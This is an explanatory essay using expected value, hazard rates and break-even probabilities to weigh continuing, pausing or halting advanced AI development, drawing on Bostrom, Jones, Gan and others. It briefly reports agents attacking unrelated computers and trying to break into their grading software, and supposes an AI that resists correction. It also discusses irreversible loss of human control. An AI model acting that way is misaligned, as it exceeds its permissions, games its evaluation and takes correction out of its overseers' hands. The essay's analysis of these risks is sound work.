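# When small gains in the probability of success justify continuing a risky program

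## The choice between continuing, pausing and halting

Some programs can end in either great benefit or irreversible disaster. Research may improve the odds of success and still leave success unlikely. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, can be used to ask whether the improvement justifies continuing. The problem arises on a small scale for a heart patient facing a dangerous operation, and on the largest scale in the development of ever more capable artificial intelligence.

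The leading AI companies aim to build systems that can do anything a human can do. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building such systems, argues that superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, would probably follow quickly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that success might bring cures for all diseases and therapies that return the old and sick to youthful health. Failure could mean that people permanently lose control of the systems, and perhaps that everyone dies.

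### Why alignment research may fail

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It is the main part of safety research, which also includes testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Developers already see systems pursue goals that nobody gave them. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the software that graded them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have done catastrophic damage.

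Success is doubtful partly because the research has to begin before the systems that matter most exist. As Bostrom notes, researchers can study earlier systems and develop techniques that seem likely to carry over, but they cannot test those techniques on algorithms that nobody has written yet. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on the subject in his own name, thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, so he puts much of his hope in AI systems that would do the research themselves. The economist Li Gan writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how much protection a month of research provides, and he calls this the central unknown of his analysis.

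Informed people disagree widely about the odds. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50 percent (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). He doesn't claim that the number is precise. It reflects basic disputes about AI safety that he believes will stay open until it is too late to change course. Amodei is more hopeful and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Because none of these judgments rests on a measured success rate, it makes sense to treat the odds as a variable and ask what follows at different values.

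Engineers can usually learn from a failure and try again, but they might not be able to after the catastrophe Gan defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In his account, the danger rises with capability because stronger systems are more likely to have the wrong goals and are also harder to contain. The people who would have to correct the mistake may therefore no longer have the power to do so, and nobody would be left to correct it if the result were extinction.

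### Four courses of action

A developer, a government, or many governments acting together can choose among four options. They can continue the program without alignment research, continue it alongside that research, pause it for a time while the research goes on, or halt it with no date for resuming. Slower development, which several people now propose, falls between continuing with research and pausing with research.

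A halt need not be permanent. Bostrom remarks that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known advocates of a ban, propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. A pause need not include research. Gan distinguishes a pause in which a company uses all its computing power to serve customers from one in which it uses the computing power freed by the pause for safety research. A pause without research may still have some use, for instance by giving time for negotiation, but it does little to make the next model safer.

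Much of the argument over AI considers only two of these options. People who liken AI development to Russian roulette compare continuing with halting, and they treat halting as safe. Bostrom objects that 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence, and he prefers to compare developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. But his first model also has only two options, launching immediately and never launching, and he calls it binary before he turns to timing.

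In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei compares another pair of courses to explain why he helped to found Anthropic. He argues that a careful company can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without that company. That may well be true, but it leaves open whether the program should continue at all, because the program continues whether or not the company exists.

The option of pausing while research continues is easily left out of both comparisons. Carlsmith makes a related complaint about the most extreme proposals for restraint, which would shut down nearly all AI development indefinitely. Restraint is supposed to gain time for alignment research, but a rule that stops all AI work would stop that research too. He thinks one of the hardest parts of the problem is writing a rule that forbids the dangerous work but permits the protective work.

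People with influence over AI policy were defending very different courses in 2026:

- Yudkowsky and Soares want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms, as Bostrom summarizes their 2025 book.
- Amodei wants companies to slow their gains in capability, though he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".
- The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible and then an international deal to slow down, according to Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.
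- Bostrom examines moving quickly to the point where highly capable AI is ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would also ban AI systems already in use.

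### Expected value and a common scale

The usual way to compare continuing, pausing and halting is by their *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of each choice's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying $50 has an expected value of $5, even though it pays either $50 or nothing.

Suppose, here and in later examples, that success is worth 100, disaster 0 and halting 40. The value of halting must cover everything that follows from stopping, including the benefits forgone and any danger that remains. A value of 40 means that halting is as good as a gamble with a 40 percent chance of success and a 60 percent chance of disaster. This value is illustrative. Someone who thinks a world without superintelligence would do nearly as well as a world with it should set the value far higher, and someone who expects other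 disasters in a world without it should set the value lower.

Now suppose the chance of success is 30 percent without alignment research and 35 percent with it. Continuing is worth 0.30 × 100 + 0.70 × 0 = 30 without the research and 35 with it. The gain of five percentage points makes the research well worth doing if the program will continue anyway. But halting is worth 40, so it is better than continuing even with the research.

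### Hazard

Disaster can strike during a pause with research. The *hazard* is the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes now, given that it has not struck yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of disaster over that time is 1 − e^(−*H*). In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month lasts for a year, so the cumulative hazard is 0.12 and the probability of disaster within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

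The answer is slightly less than 12 percent because an irreversible disaster can happen only once. A world that loses control of AI in March cannot lose it again in April, so April's hazard applies only if March went well. The exponential comes from the same fact. If we divide the year into *n* equal intervals, the chance of getting safely through one of them is 1 − 0.12/*n*, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − 0.12/*n*)^*n*. As *n* grows, this approaches e^(−0.12), or about 0.887.

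The correction matters a great deal only when the hazard is large. Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes eighteen months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project's worked example puts the probability of catastrophe over that period at 75 percent, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39. If research halved the hazard throughout, the total would fall to about 0.69 and the probability to 50 percent. Halving a cumulative hazard of 0.12 lowers the probability only from about 11 percent to about 6, so the same proportional reduction gains much less in a fairly safe program than in a very dangerous one.

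### State risk and step risk

*State risk* is danger that builds up with the time spent at a given level of capability, so waiting increases it. *Step risk*, sometimes called transition risk, is danger that comes with each advance to a higher level, however fast developers make it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) credits the distinction to a 2014 book by Bostrom. The paper's example of a state risk is an asteroid strike, which becomes more likely the longer humanity remains exposed, and its example of a step risk is the creation of the first superintelligence.

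AI development carries both kinds of risk at once. A model in use has repeated opportunities to act against its developers' intentions. If the hazard is 0.01 a month, the chance of disaster is 11 percent after one year and 21 percent after two. Training a stronger model carries a different risk because nobody yet knows its properties. If each of five advances has a 3 percent chance of causing disaster, the five together have about a 14 percent chance, whether they take five months or five years. Bostrom's heart patient also faces both kinds of risk, a small daily one from the disease and a large one-time one from the operation.

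Slower development is therefore not safer in itself. As Gan points out in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. In the baseline case in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), catastrophe again has a probability of 75 percent, and the two kinds of risk contribute equally, about 0.69 each. If developers spend twice as long at every level of capability and learn nothing about safety in the extra time, state risk doubles to 1.39, the total rises to 2.08, and the probability of catastrophe rises to about 88 percent.

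Knowledge gained from safety research can reverse this result. In the same model, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 0.36 of what it would have been. During a pause, step risk stops, while state risk continues at the frozen level of capability and declines as researchers learn more. The case for a pause with research therefore depends on how fast researchers learn compared with how dangerous it is to wait.

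In the earlier example, continuing with research was worth 35 and halting was worth 40. If a one-year pause raises the chance of success to 50 percent, and the hazard during that year is 0.01 a month, then the chance of reaching the end of the pause is 89 percent. The overall chance of success is 0.887 × 50, or about 44 percent.

| Course | Chance of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Continue without research | 30% | 30 |
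| Continue with research | 35% | 35 |
| Pause for a year with research, then continue | 44% | 44 |
| Halt | none while the halt lasts | 40 |

The pause is the best option, but only at that hazard. At 0.03 a month, the chance of getting through the year falls to about 70 percent, and the pause is worth 35, compared with 40 for halting. The comparison leaves out the benefits that people lose by waiting a year. It also assumes that a halt takes the dangerous models out of use, while a pause keeps them running for researchers to study. A halt that left the same models running would carry the same hazard every month and would be worth less than 40.

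### What the decision depends on

The starting point is the probability of success without the research, and the gain is how much the research adds to that probability. Both must be compared with the value of halting before a choice can be made, and people may disagree about that value even when they agree on every technical fact. The exposure, which is the danger faced while the research is being done, can cancel out the gain before the research produces it.

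The other two quantities are harder to fit into a table. The first is spillover, the part of safety research that also advances capability or makes it arrive sooner. Gan's companion paper allows for it, since legitimate safety work can make models more capable. The second is how rivals respond. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped advancing, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. From then on, the danger would depend on what the rival chose to do.

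## How likely success must be before continuing beats halting

In the earlier example, alignment research was well worth doing if the program continued, but continuing was still worse than halting. People who argue about such research often confuse the question of whether to fund it, given that the program will continue, with the question of whether the program should continue at all. A charity that funds alignment research but has no power over AI companies faces only the first question, while a government that could stop the companies faces both.

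### The funding test and the halting test

Let *S*, *D* and *H* be the values of success, disaster and halting. Let *p* be the probability of success without the research, *g* the gain written as a fraction, and *c* the cost of the research on the same scale as the other values. Continuing without the research is worth

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*D*

and continuing with it is worth

(*p* + *g*)*S* + (1 − *p* − *g*)*D* − *c*.

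The difference between them is *g*(*S* − *D*) − *c*, so the research is worth funding if

*g*(*S* − *D*) > *c*.

This funding test doesn't depend on the starting probability, so raising the chance of success by two percentage points is worth as much to a program that starts at 5 percent as to one that starts at 60 percent. The test doesn't depend on the value of halting either, because it applies to a funder who cannot stop the program.

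The halting test compares continuing with research against *H*. Continuing is better if

*p* + *g* > (*H* + *c* − *D*) / (*S* − *D*).

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*, the probability of success at which continuing and halting are equally good. The cost raises it slightly, assuming that halting saves the money.

Suppose research adds two percentage points to the probability of success and costs 0.5, with success again worth 100, disaster 0 and halting 40. The gain is worth 0.02 × 100 = 2, four times the cost, so the research passes the funding test whatever the starting odds. But continuing beats halting only if the probability of success with the research is above 40.5 percent.

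| Chance of success without research | Continue without research | Continue with research | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 6.5 | 40 |
| 38% | 38 | 39.5 | 40 |
| 39% | 39 | 40.5 | 40 |
| 60% | 60 | 61.5 | 40 |

If the probability of success starts at 5 percent, continuing with research that adds two points is worth 6.5, and the gain would have to exceed 35.5 points for continuing to beat halting. If it starts at 39 percent, the same two-point gain is enough to make continuing better than halting. If it starts at 60 percent, continuing is already better, and the research slightly increases its value.

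The research changes the decision only if halting is better without it and continuing is better with it. Here that requires a starting probability of success between 38.5 and 40 percent. This range is 1.5 points wide, the two-point gain minus half a point for the cost. A 20-point gain at the same cost would widen the range to 20.5 to 40 percent, while research that fails the funding test never changes the decision. Informed people's estimates of success differ by tens of percentage points, so a small gain will seldom change the decision for any of them.

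Relative gains can mislead. A rise from 5 to 7 percent is a 40 percent improvement, but neither test depends on that ratio. A strong case for alignment research also doesn't by itself justify continuing the program. Someone who thinks the program should stop tomorrow can consistently fund alignment research today, because the program may not stop.

Assuming a worse disaster can strengthen the case for the research while weakening the case for continuing. If disaster is worth −100 instead of 0, perhaps because survivors would live on in misery, the two-point gain is worth 4 instead of 2, but the break-even probability rises from 40.5 to about 70 percent.

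### What halting is worth

If disaster is worth 0 and the cost is negligible, the break-even probability of success is *H*/*S*, where *H* is the value of halting and *S* is the value of success. Bostrom gets very different answers from his go/no-go model by changing one assumption about what success would bring.

He assumes that without superintelligence people alive today have 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy, 73, and the median age, a little over 30. If superintelligence succeeds, he assumes medicine will hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If it fails, he assumes everyone dies at once. Launching superintelligence therefore raises life expectancy if the chance of success exceeds 40/1,400, or about 3 percent, so even a risk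 of extinction of about 97 percent would be just acceptable. If aging proved hard to treat and success brought only 20 extra years, people would have 60 years left instead of 40, and the break-even probability would be 40/60, or about 67 percent.

Suppose research raises the chance of success from 5 to 7 percent. If success means 1,400 years of life, continuing already beats halting at 5 percent, but if it means 60 years, even 7 percent is 60 percentage points too low. The research changes neither decision, because both depend on what superintelligence could do for medicine.

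Bostrom also considers that lives after success might be better, not just longer. If a year of life after success were worth two of today's, both thresholds would halve, to about 1.4 percent and 33 percent. He adds that misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction, perhaps as high as 100 percent on his assumptions.

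Other changes raise the threshold. The model treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40, but few people seem to value their lives this way. As Bostrom says, few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. His later models therefore include modest diminishing returns to extra years of life, using a typical value from health economics. With that adjustment, a person would need about a 60 percent chance of doubling their lifespan to accept the gamble, and the 3 percent threshold in the go/no-go model would rise to about 7 percent.

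The 40-year figure may be too low, because medicine may improve without superintelligence. If ordinary research, or AI much weaker than superintelligence, extended the average remaining life to 200 years, the break-even probability would be 200/1,400, or about 14 percent. That is still low, but it is five times as high as before, even though the danger of AI is unchanged.

### Whose interests count

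All these figures count only people alive now. Bostrom calls this the person-affecting perspective. An impersonal perspective would also count future people whose existence depends on what we choose, but he leaves that analysis for later work.

On the impersonal view, even a very long halt may do little harm if humanity survives it and then tries again with better odds. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom showed that very long delays to technology can in theory be best on this view if they lower existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom writes that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest preparing for a later attempt by creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the transition.

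The value of halting can include the chance that a later attempt succeeds. Suppose that humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving a halt and resuming development, and that the later attempt would have an 80 percent chance of success. If the delay loses no value, halting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72. A program with a 60 percent chance of success is worth only 60, so it should stop, even though its chance of success is twenty times Bostrom's 3 percent threshold.

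This argument weakens if the halt might never end. Bostrom warns that a pause presented as brief could become a permanent ban. Suppose humanity is certain to survive but has only an even chance of ever resuming, and a world that never resumes is worth 10. Halting is then worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 10 = 45. Concern for future generations therefore favors halts that people can later lift.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's exclusive focus on people alive today and thinks that Bostrom misrepresents them. Most of Bostrom's analysis counts their well-being but leaves out much of what they want, including any wish that humanity continue after them. Häggström suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should build superintelligence without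 the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

The halting test can account for the objection about preferences. If someone regards the end of humanity as a loss equal to 1,000 years of their own life, on top of their own death, then disaster is worth −1,000, halting 40 and success 1,400. The break-even probability rises from 3 percent to 1,040/2,400, or 43 percent. Consent is a different kind of objection because it concerns who has the right to accept the gamble for everyone else, and a favorable expected value doesn't give anyone that right.

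Häggström is also angry about how Bostrom presents the work. He calls the passage that limits the analysis to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown reckless recommendations by saying they were only calculations. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he leaves for later, because a catastrophe might come before the later work does.

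Bostrom writes in his paper's conclusion that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In reply to critics, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out what each component implies. He added that the impersonal perspective is even further from how governments make decisions, since they do little for people who might live thousands of years from now.

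That is a reasonable defense of doing the calculation, but it also limits what we can conclude from the result. The 3 percent threshold applies to someone who holds only the person-affecting stance. Someone who gave it equal weight with the impersonal view in the example above would value halting at about 37, halfway between 3 and 72. This assumes that the difference between success and disaster matters equally on both views. An advocate of future generations would say that far more is at stake on the impersonal view, which would move the answer toward 72.

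### Greater wealth and longer lives

Superintelligence might make people much richer as well as longer-lived, and the value of halting depends on how much they would gain from the wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a one-time risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. His rule is the break-even formula with disaster worth 0 and no research cost. The largest acceptable risk is 1 − *H*/*S*, where *H* is the expected value of life without the AI and *S* is its value if the AI succeeds.

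An extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so a graph of utility against consumption is curved. Economists measure the curvature with a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion, written γ. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of utility however rich they are, and utility can grow without limit. If γ is greater than 1, utility can't rise above a fixed level, however much consumption grows.

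The upper limit on utility can be close to today's level. In the United States, people's willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. Jones fits his utility function to that figure. With γ = 2, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption and today's level is 1. A year is therefore worth 6 today and at most 7, so unlimited wealth would raise its value by only a sixth.

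To value the whole future, Jones adds up these years and discounts later ones at 2 percent a year. Half of the discount reflects mortality of 1 percent a year, and the other half reflects giving less weight to the future. That mortality rate implies a life expectancy of 100 years. If consumption grows at a rate *r*, the total is 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + *r*). Ordinary growth of 2 percent gives 325, and growth of 10 percent with AI gives 341.7. The acceptable risk of extinction is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

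Now suppose that AI also halves mortality, so that people can expect to live for 200 years. The discount rate falls from 2 to 1.5 percent, success is worth 458, and the acceptable risk jumps to 29 percent. Longer lives have this effect because the ceiling limits what a year can be worth but not how many years people can have. Jones calculates the acceptable risk for several levels of curvature, including an extreme case in which AI delivers unlimited consumption at once:

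| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, moving from 10 percent growth to unlimited consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, while halving mortality raises it by 24. With γ at 1 or below, a society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited consumption. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and much work in economics uses values of γ above 1.

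The answer also depends on the size of the risk when AI is dangerous every year it runs. In a simpler version of the model, AI raises growth to 10 percent and carries a fixed annual chance of extinction. Society should stop using it once the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk. With an annual risk of 1 percent, that ratio is 10. The value of a year starts at 6 and rises as people get richer. If γ is 1, it rises so slowly that AI should run for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a one-in-three total risk of extinction. If γ is 2, AI should run for only four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. With an annual risk of 2 percent, the ratio is 5, below the starting value of 6, so society should stop immediately for either value of γ.

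The same reasoning implies that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, since a year of life is worth fewer years of consumption to them and growth would help them more. Estimating a single value of halting for the whole world therefore obscures conflicts of interest between rich and poor. Bostrom makes a similar point about the old and the sick, who have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one.

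Jones's model gives a much lower acceptable risk than Bostrom's, and the difference in life expectancy after success explains only part of the gap. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, γ of 2 and 10 percent growth, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 50 percent, compared with 97 percent in Bostrom's model. Discounting accounts for much of the rest. Bostrom's go/no-go model gives the thousandth year of life the same weight as the first, while later centuries count for very little in Jones's.

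Giving more weight to the future can greatly raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. Jones lowers the discount rate in the case where consumption is unlimited and γ is 2. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would also live longer.

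The 91 percent figure comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever, so it doesn't fully answer people who would halt for the sake of future generations. If a later and safer attempt could deliver the same long lives, halting would preserve most of their value. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI while safety work can still lower the risk. He also points out that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than he calculates.

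### Disasters that come later

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider disasters that strike long after an apparent success. The term "p(doom)" informally means the probability that AI will cause human extinction or permanently deprive people of control. Growiec and Prettner suppose that AI which takes over all important decisions could raise growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, and they ask how much risk a benevolent planner choosing for everyone would accept. In their main case, with γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. With γ at 1, the limit would be about 45 percent.

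The figure of 0.28 percent depends heavily on how they set the scale of utility. Their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be worth nothing. At γ = 1.5, a year of life today therefore has 99.5 percent of the utility that unlimited wealth could give it, compared with 86 percent in Jones's model at γ = 2. AI could add almost nothing to that utility, particularly as their main case includes no increase in life expectancy. Jones ties his scale to evidence about how people trade money against the risk of death, so his figures are a better guide to how much risk is acceptable. Both papers support the conclusion that greater wealth alone justifies little risk once γ is well above 1.

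The acceptable risk of extinction depends on when extinction would happen. An AI system might begin with the right goals and go wrong later, for example if people came to understand their own values better and the system resisted correction. In the main case, the planner would accept a 1.2 percent chance of extinction after 50 years if the immediate risk was only 0.003 percent. The planner would even accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over.

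These results follow from the 0.28 percent limit and the discount rate. At 3 percent a year, a loss 50 years away counts for about 22 percent of an immediate one, so the planner would accept a probability of loss more than four times as high. A loss 196 years away counts for only 0.28 percent as much as an immediate one, so the planner would accept it even if it were certain. Anyone who finds it absurd to accept certain extinction in two centuries has a reason to reject the discount rate and the rest of the calculation.

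Growiec and Prettner also doubt that anyone like their planner will make the decision. It may be made by a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose public conduct suggests an unusual tolerance for risk and who may feel that competition forces them to gamble. The decision-maker's attitude to risk matters a great deal, because someone with γ at 1 would accept an immediate risk about 160 times as large as someone with γ at 1.5 would.

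### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead, so he applies the funding test. US agencies generally value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that price, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that amount comes to roughly 5 percent of GDP a year, which would be worth spending if it removed the whole risk. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

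Jones's full model allows for spending that removes only part of the risk. In the baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after ten years. At most half of that risk is avoidable, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was very small or the spending did too little. In an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), he said the right amount is much larger than current spending.

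The baseline result fails a simple version of the funding test. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The mismatch appears to come from the units in the March 2025 draft, which measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of income as a single unit. The large percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much a government should spend.

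A smaller budget is easier to justify. Gilson reports that Jones's modeling supports spending at least 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Over ten years that is about $8,500 per person, so the spending passes the funding test if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.085 of a percentage point. With the effectiveness Jones assumes in his baseline, it would lower a 1 percent risk by about 0.03 points, which is too little, and a 10 percent risk by about 0.3 points, which is more than enough. The spending breaks even at a risk of about 2.5 percent, or lower if we also count future generations.

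Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption their planner would give up for safety if nobody could halt AI development. With γ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption in this scenario grows by 30 percent a year and would return to its original level in about seven years. With γ above 1, the planner would give up almost everything. Yet with γ at 1.5, the same planner would refuse to build the AI if the risk exceeded 0.28 percent. The planner would give up so much for safety because it places such a high value on the world that the program puts at risk.

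## Very small probabilities and very large stakes

The break-even probability falls as success becomes more valuable compared with halting. If success were worth a trillion times as much as halting, a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of success would easily pass the halting test. Some philosophers think the stakes are that large, because success could lead to a future with an enormous number of people. Any gain from research, however small, can then seem reason enough to continue.

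### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how much humanity loses by being slow to settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each of them, every century of delay would mean about 10^23 fewer lives, or more than ten trillion fewer a second. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

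Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who counts all future lives should put safety far ahead of speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last years or decades. By his estimate, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

That figure follows from assuming that a good future would last a billion years and that every year of it would be equally valuable. A delay of 10 million years then loses 1 percent of that future, which is about what one percentage point of probability is worth if success is already likely. If the chance of success starts at 30 percent, a rise to 31 percent justifies a delay of up to about 32 million years, because a delay loses nothing if the program would have failed anyway.

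The same argument favors halting whenever a halt raises the chance of success by a percentage point. Suppose continuing with research has a 35 percent chance of success, while stopping for a thousand years and then trying again has a 36 percent chance, allowing for the possibility that humanity dies out first or never resumes. The halt loses only a millionth of the future, so the extra percentage point makes it clearly better. Making the future a trillion times as valuable doesn't strengthen the case for continuing, because it multiplies the value of both options by the same amount.

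For someone who reasons this way, a halt has a value of 40 if it leaves humanity with a 40 percent chance of eventual success. Vast stakes favor continuing a program with poor odds only if halting would forfeit what is at stake, for example because nobody could ever lift the halt.

In 2003, Bostrom made an exception for the person-affecting perspective, which his 2026 paper adopts, so the two papers can reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other.

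The figure of 10 million years also assumes that surviving now leads to a very long future. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* objects that lowering a near-term risk may mainly make modestly better worlds more likely and hardly affect the chance of astronomically good ones. This could be true if later dangers remain. If humanity survived AI but then faced a 1 percent risk of extinction every century, its future would last 10,000 years on average, and a percentage point of survival would be worth only 100 years. Bostrom's figure assumes that success makes the world safe more or less for good. Aligned superintelligence might do that, but the assumption is a strong one.

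Calculating an expected value on this scale may be impossible. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution for the value of humanity's future that has no defined average. In one such distribution, extreme values occur so often that the average of repeated draws never approaches a fixed value. If he is right, expected value theory on its own ranks no real option above any other, so we cannot use it alone to decide whether to fund research or to halt.

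### Small gains, small odds and log-odds

Research can add little to a program's probability of success when the program is already likely to succeed. For example, it might raise the probability from 60 to 60.1 percent. If halting is worth 40, this program should continue even without the research. A program whose probability rises from 0.1 to 20 percent gains much more from research, but it will probably still fail and should halt.

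Yudkowsky thinks humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. In 2022 he proposed that people should still try to raise the log-odds of survival, an attitude he called "dying with dignity". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts this goal for the sake of argument but questions the attitude, which its author finds demotivating, though others may not.

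The *odds* of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit to the log-odds. Each of the three changes below roughly doubles the odds, but they raise the expected value by very different amounts when success is worth 100 and disaster is worth 0.

| Chance of success | Odds | Rise in expected value |
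|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1:99 to 1:49 | 1 |
| 50% to 67% | 1:1 to 2:1 | 17 |
| 98% to 99% | 49:1 to 99:1 | 1 |

Log-odds are useful for tracking progress when the chance of success is very low. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 percent is tiny in percentage points, but several such doublings would eventually matter. The scale also helps people who disagree about the starting odds. A pessimist at 1 percent and an optimist at 50 percent might agree that a new technique would double the odds, even though the technique would be worth 17 times as much to the optimist.

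But log-odds are not enough to choose between continuing and halting, because they don't include the value of halting. A program with a 1 percent chance of success must double its odds six times to reach 39 percent. Each doubling is an equal gain in log-odds, but even after all six, halting would still be better than continuing if halting has a value of 40.

Log-odds can also mislead someone deciding whether to try a risky project. Suppose the chance of success is 10 percent, and a project is equally likely to raise it to 30 percent or lower it to 1 percent. The overall chance becomes 15.5 percent, so the project is worth trying if it is cheap. But averaging the two log-odds gives a chance of only about 6 percent, which makes the project look harmful. The right procedure is to average the probabilities first and then convert the result to log-odds.

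### Long shots at enormous prizes

A short *introduction to expected value fanaticism* imagines a potion that almost certainly kills you at once but has a one in a billion chance of giving you a happy life of a trillion years. The expected lifespan from drinking it is 1,000 years, so the arithmetic behind Bostrom's 3 percent threshold implies that a person with 40 years left should drink it.

Fanaticism is the view that any chance of a good, however tiny, is better than a modest good for certain if the uncertain good is large enough. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* illustrates this with a choice between two charities. One will certainly save a life by distributing bednets against malaria. The other funds speculative research that might, in the distant future, allow infinitely many happy lives. According to expected value theory, the research is the better choice even if its chance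 of success is one in 10^100. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

Bostrom's 2009 story "Pascal's Mugging" illustrates the problem. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him. But if Pascal gives the promise any fixed probability above zero, the mugger can name a reward large enough that its expected value exceeds the value of the wallet.

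Pascal could answer that larger promises are less believable. If the probability of payment falls with the square of the reward, for example, doubling the promise halves its expected value. This may answer the mugger, but it doesn't refute fanaticism, which concerns what to do when the probability stays the same and the reward grows.

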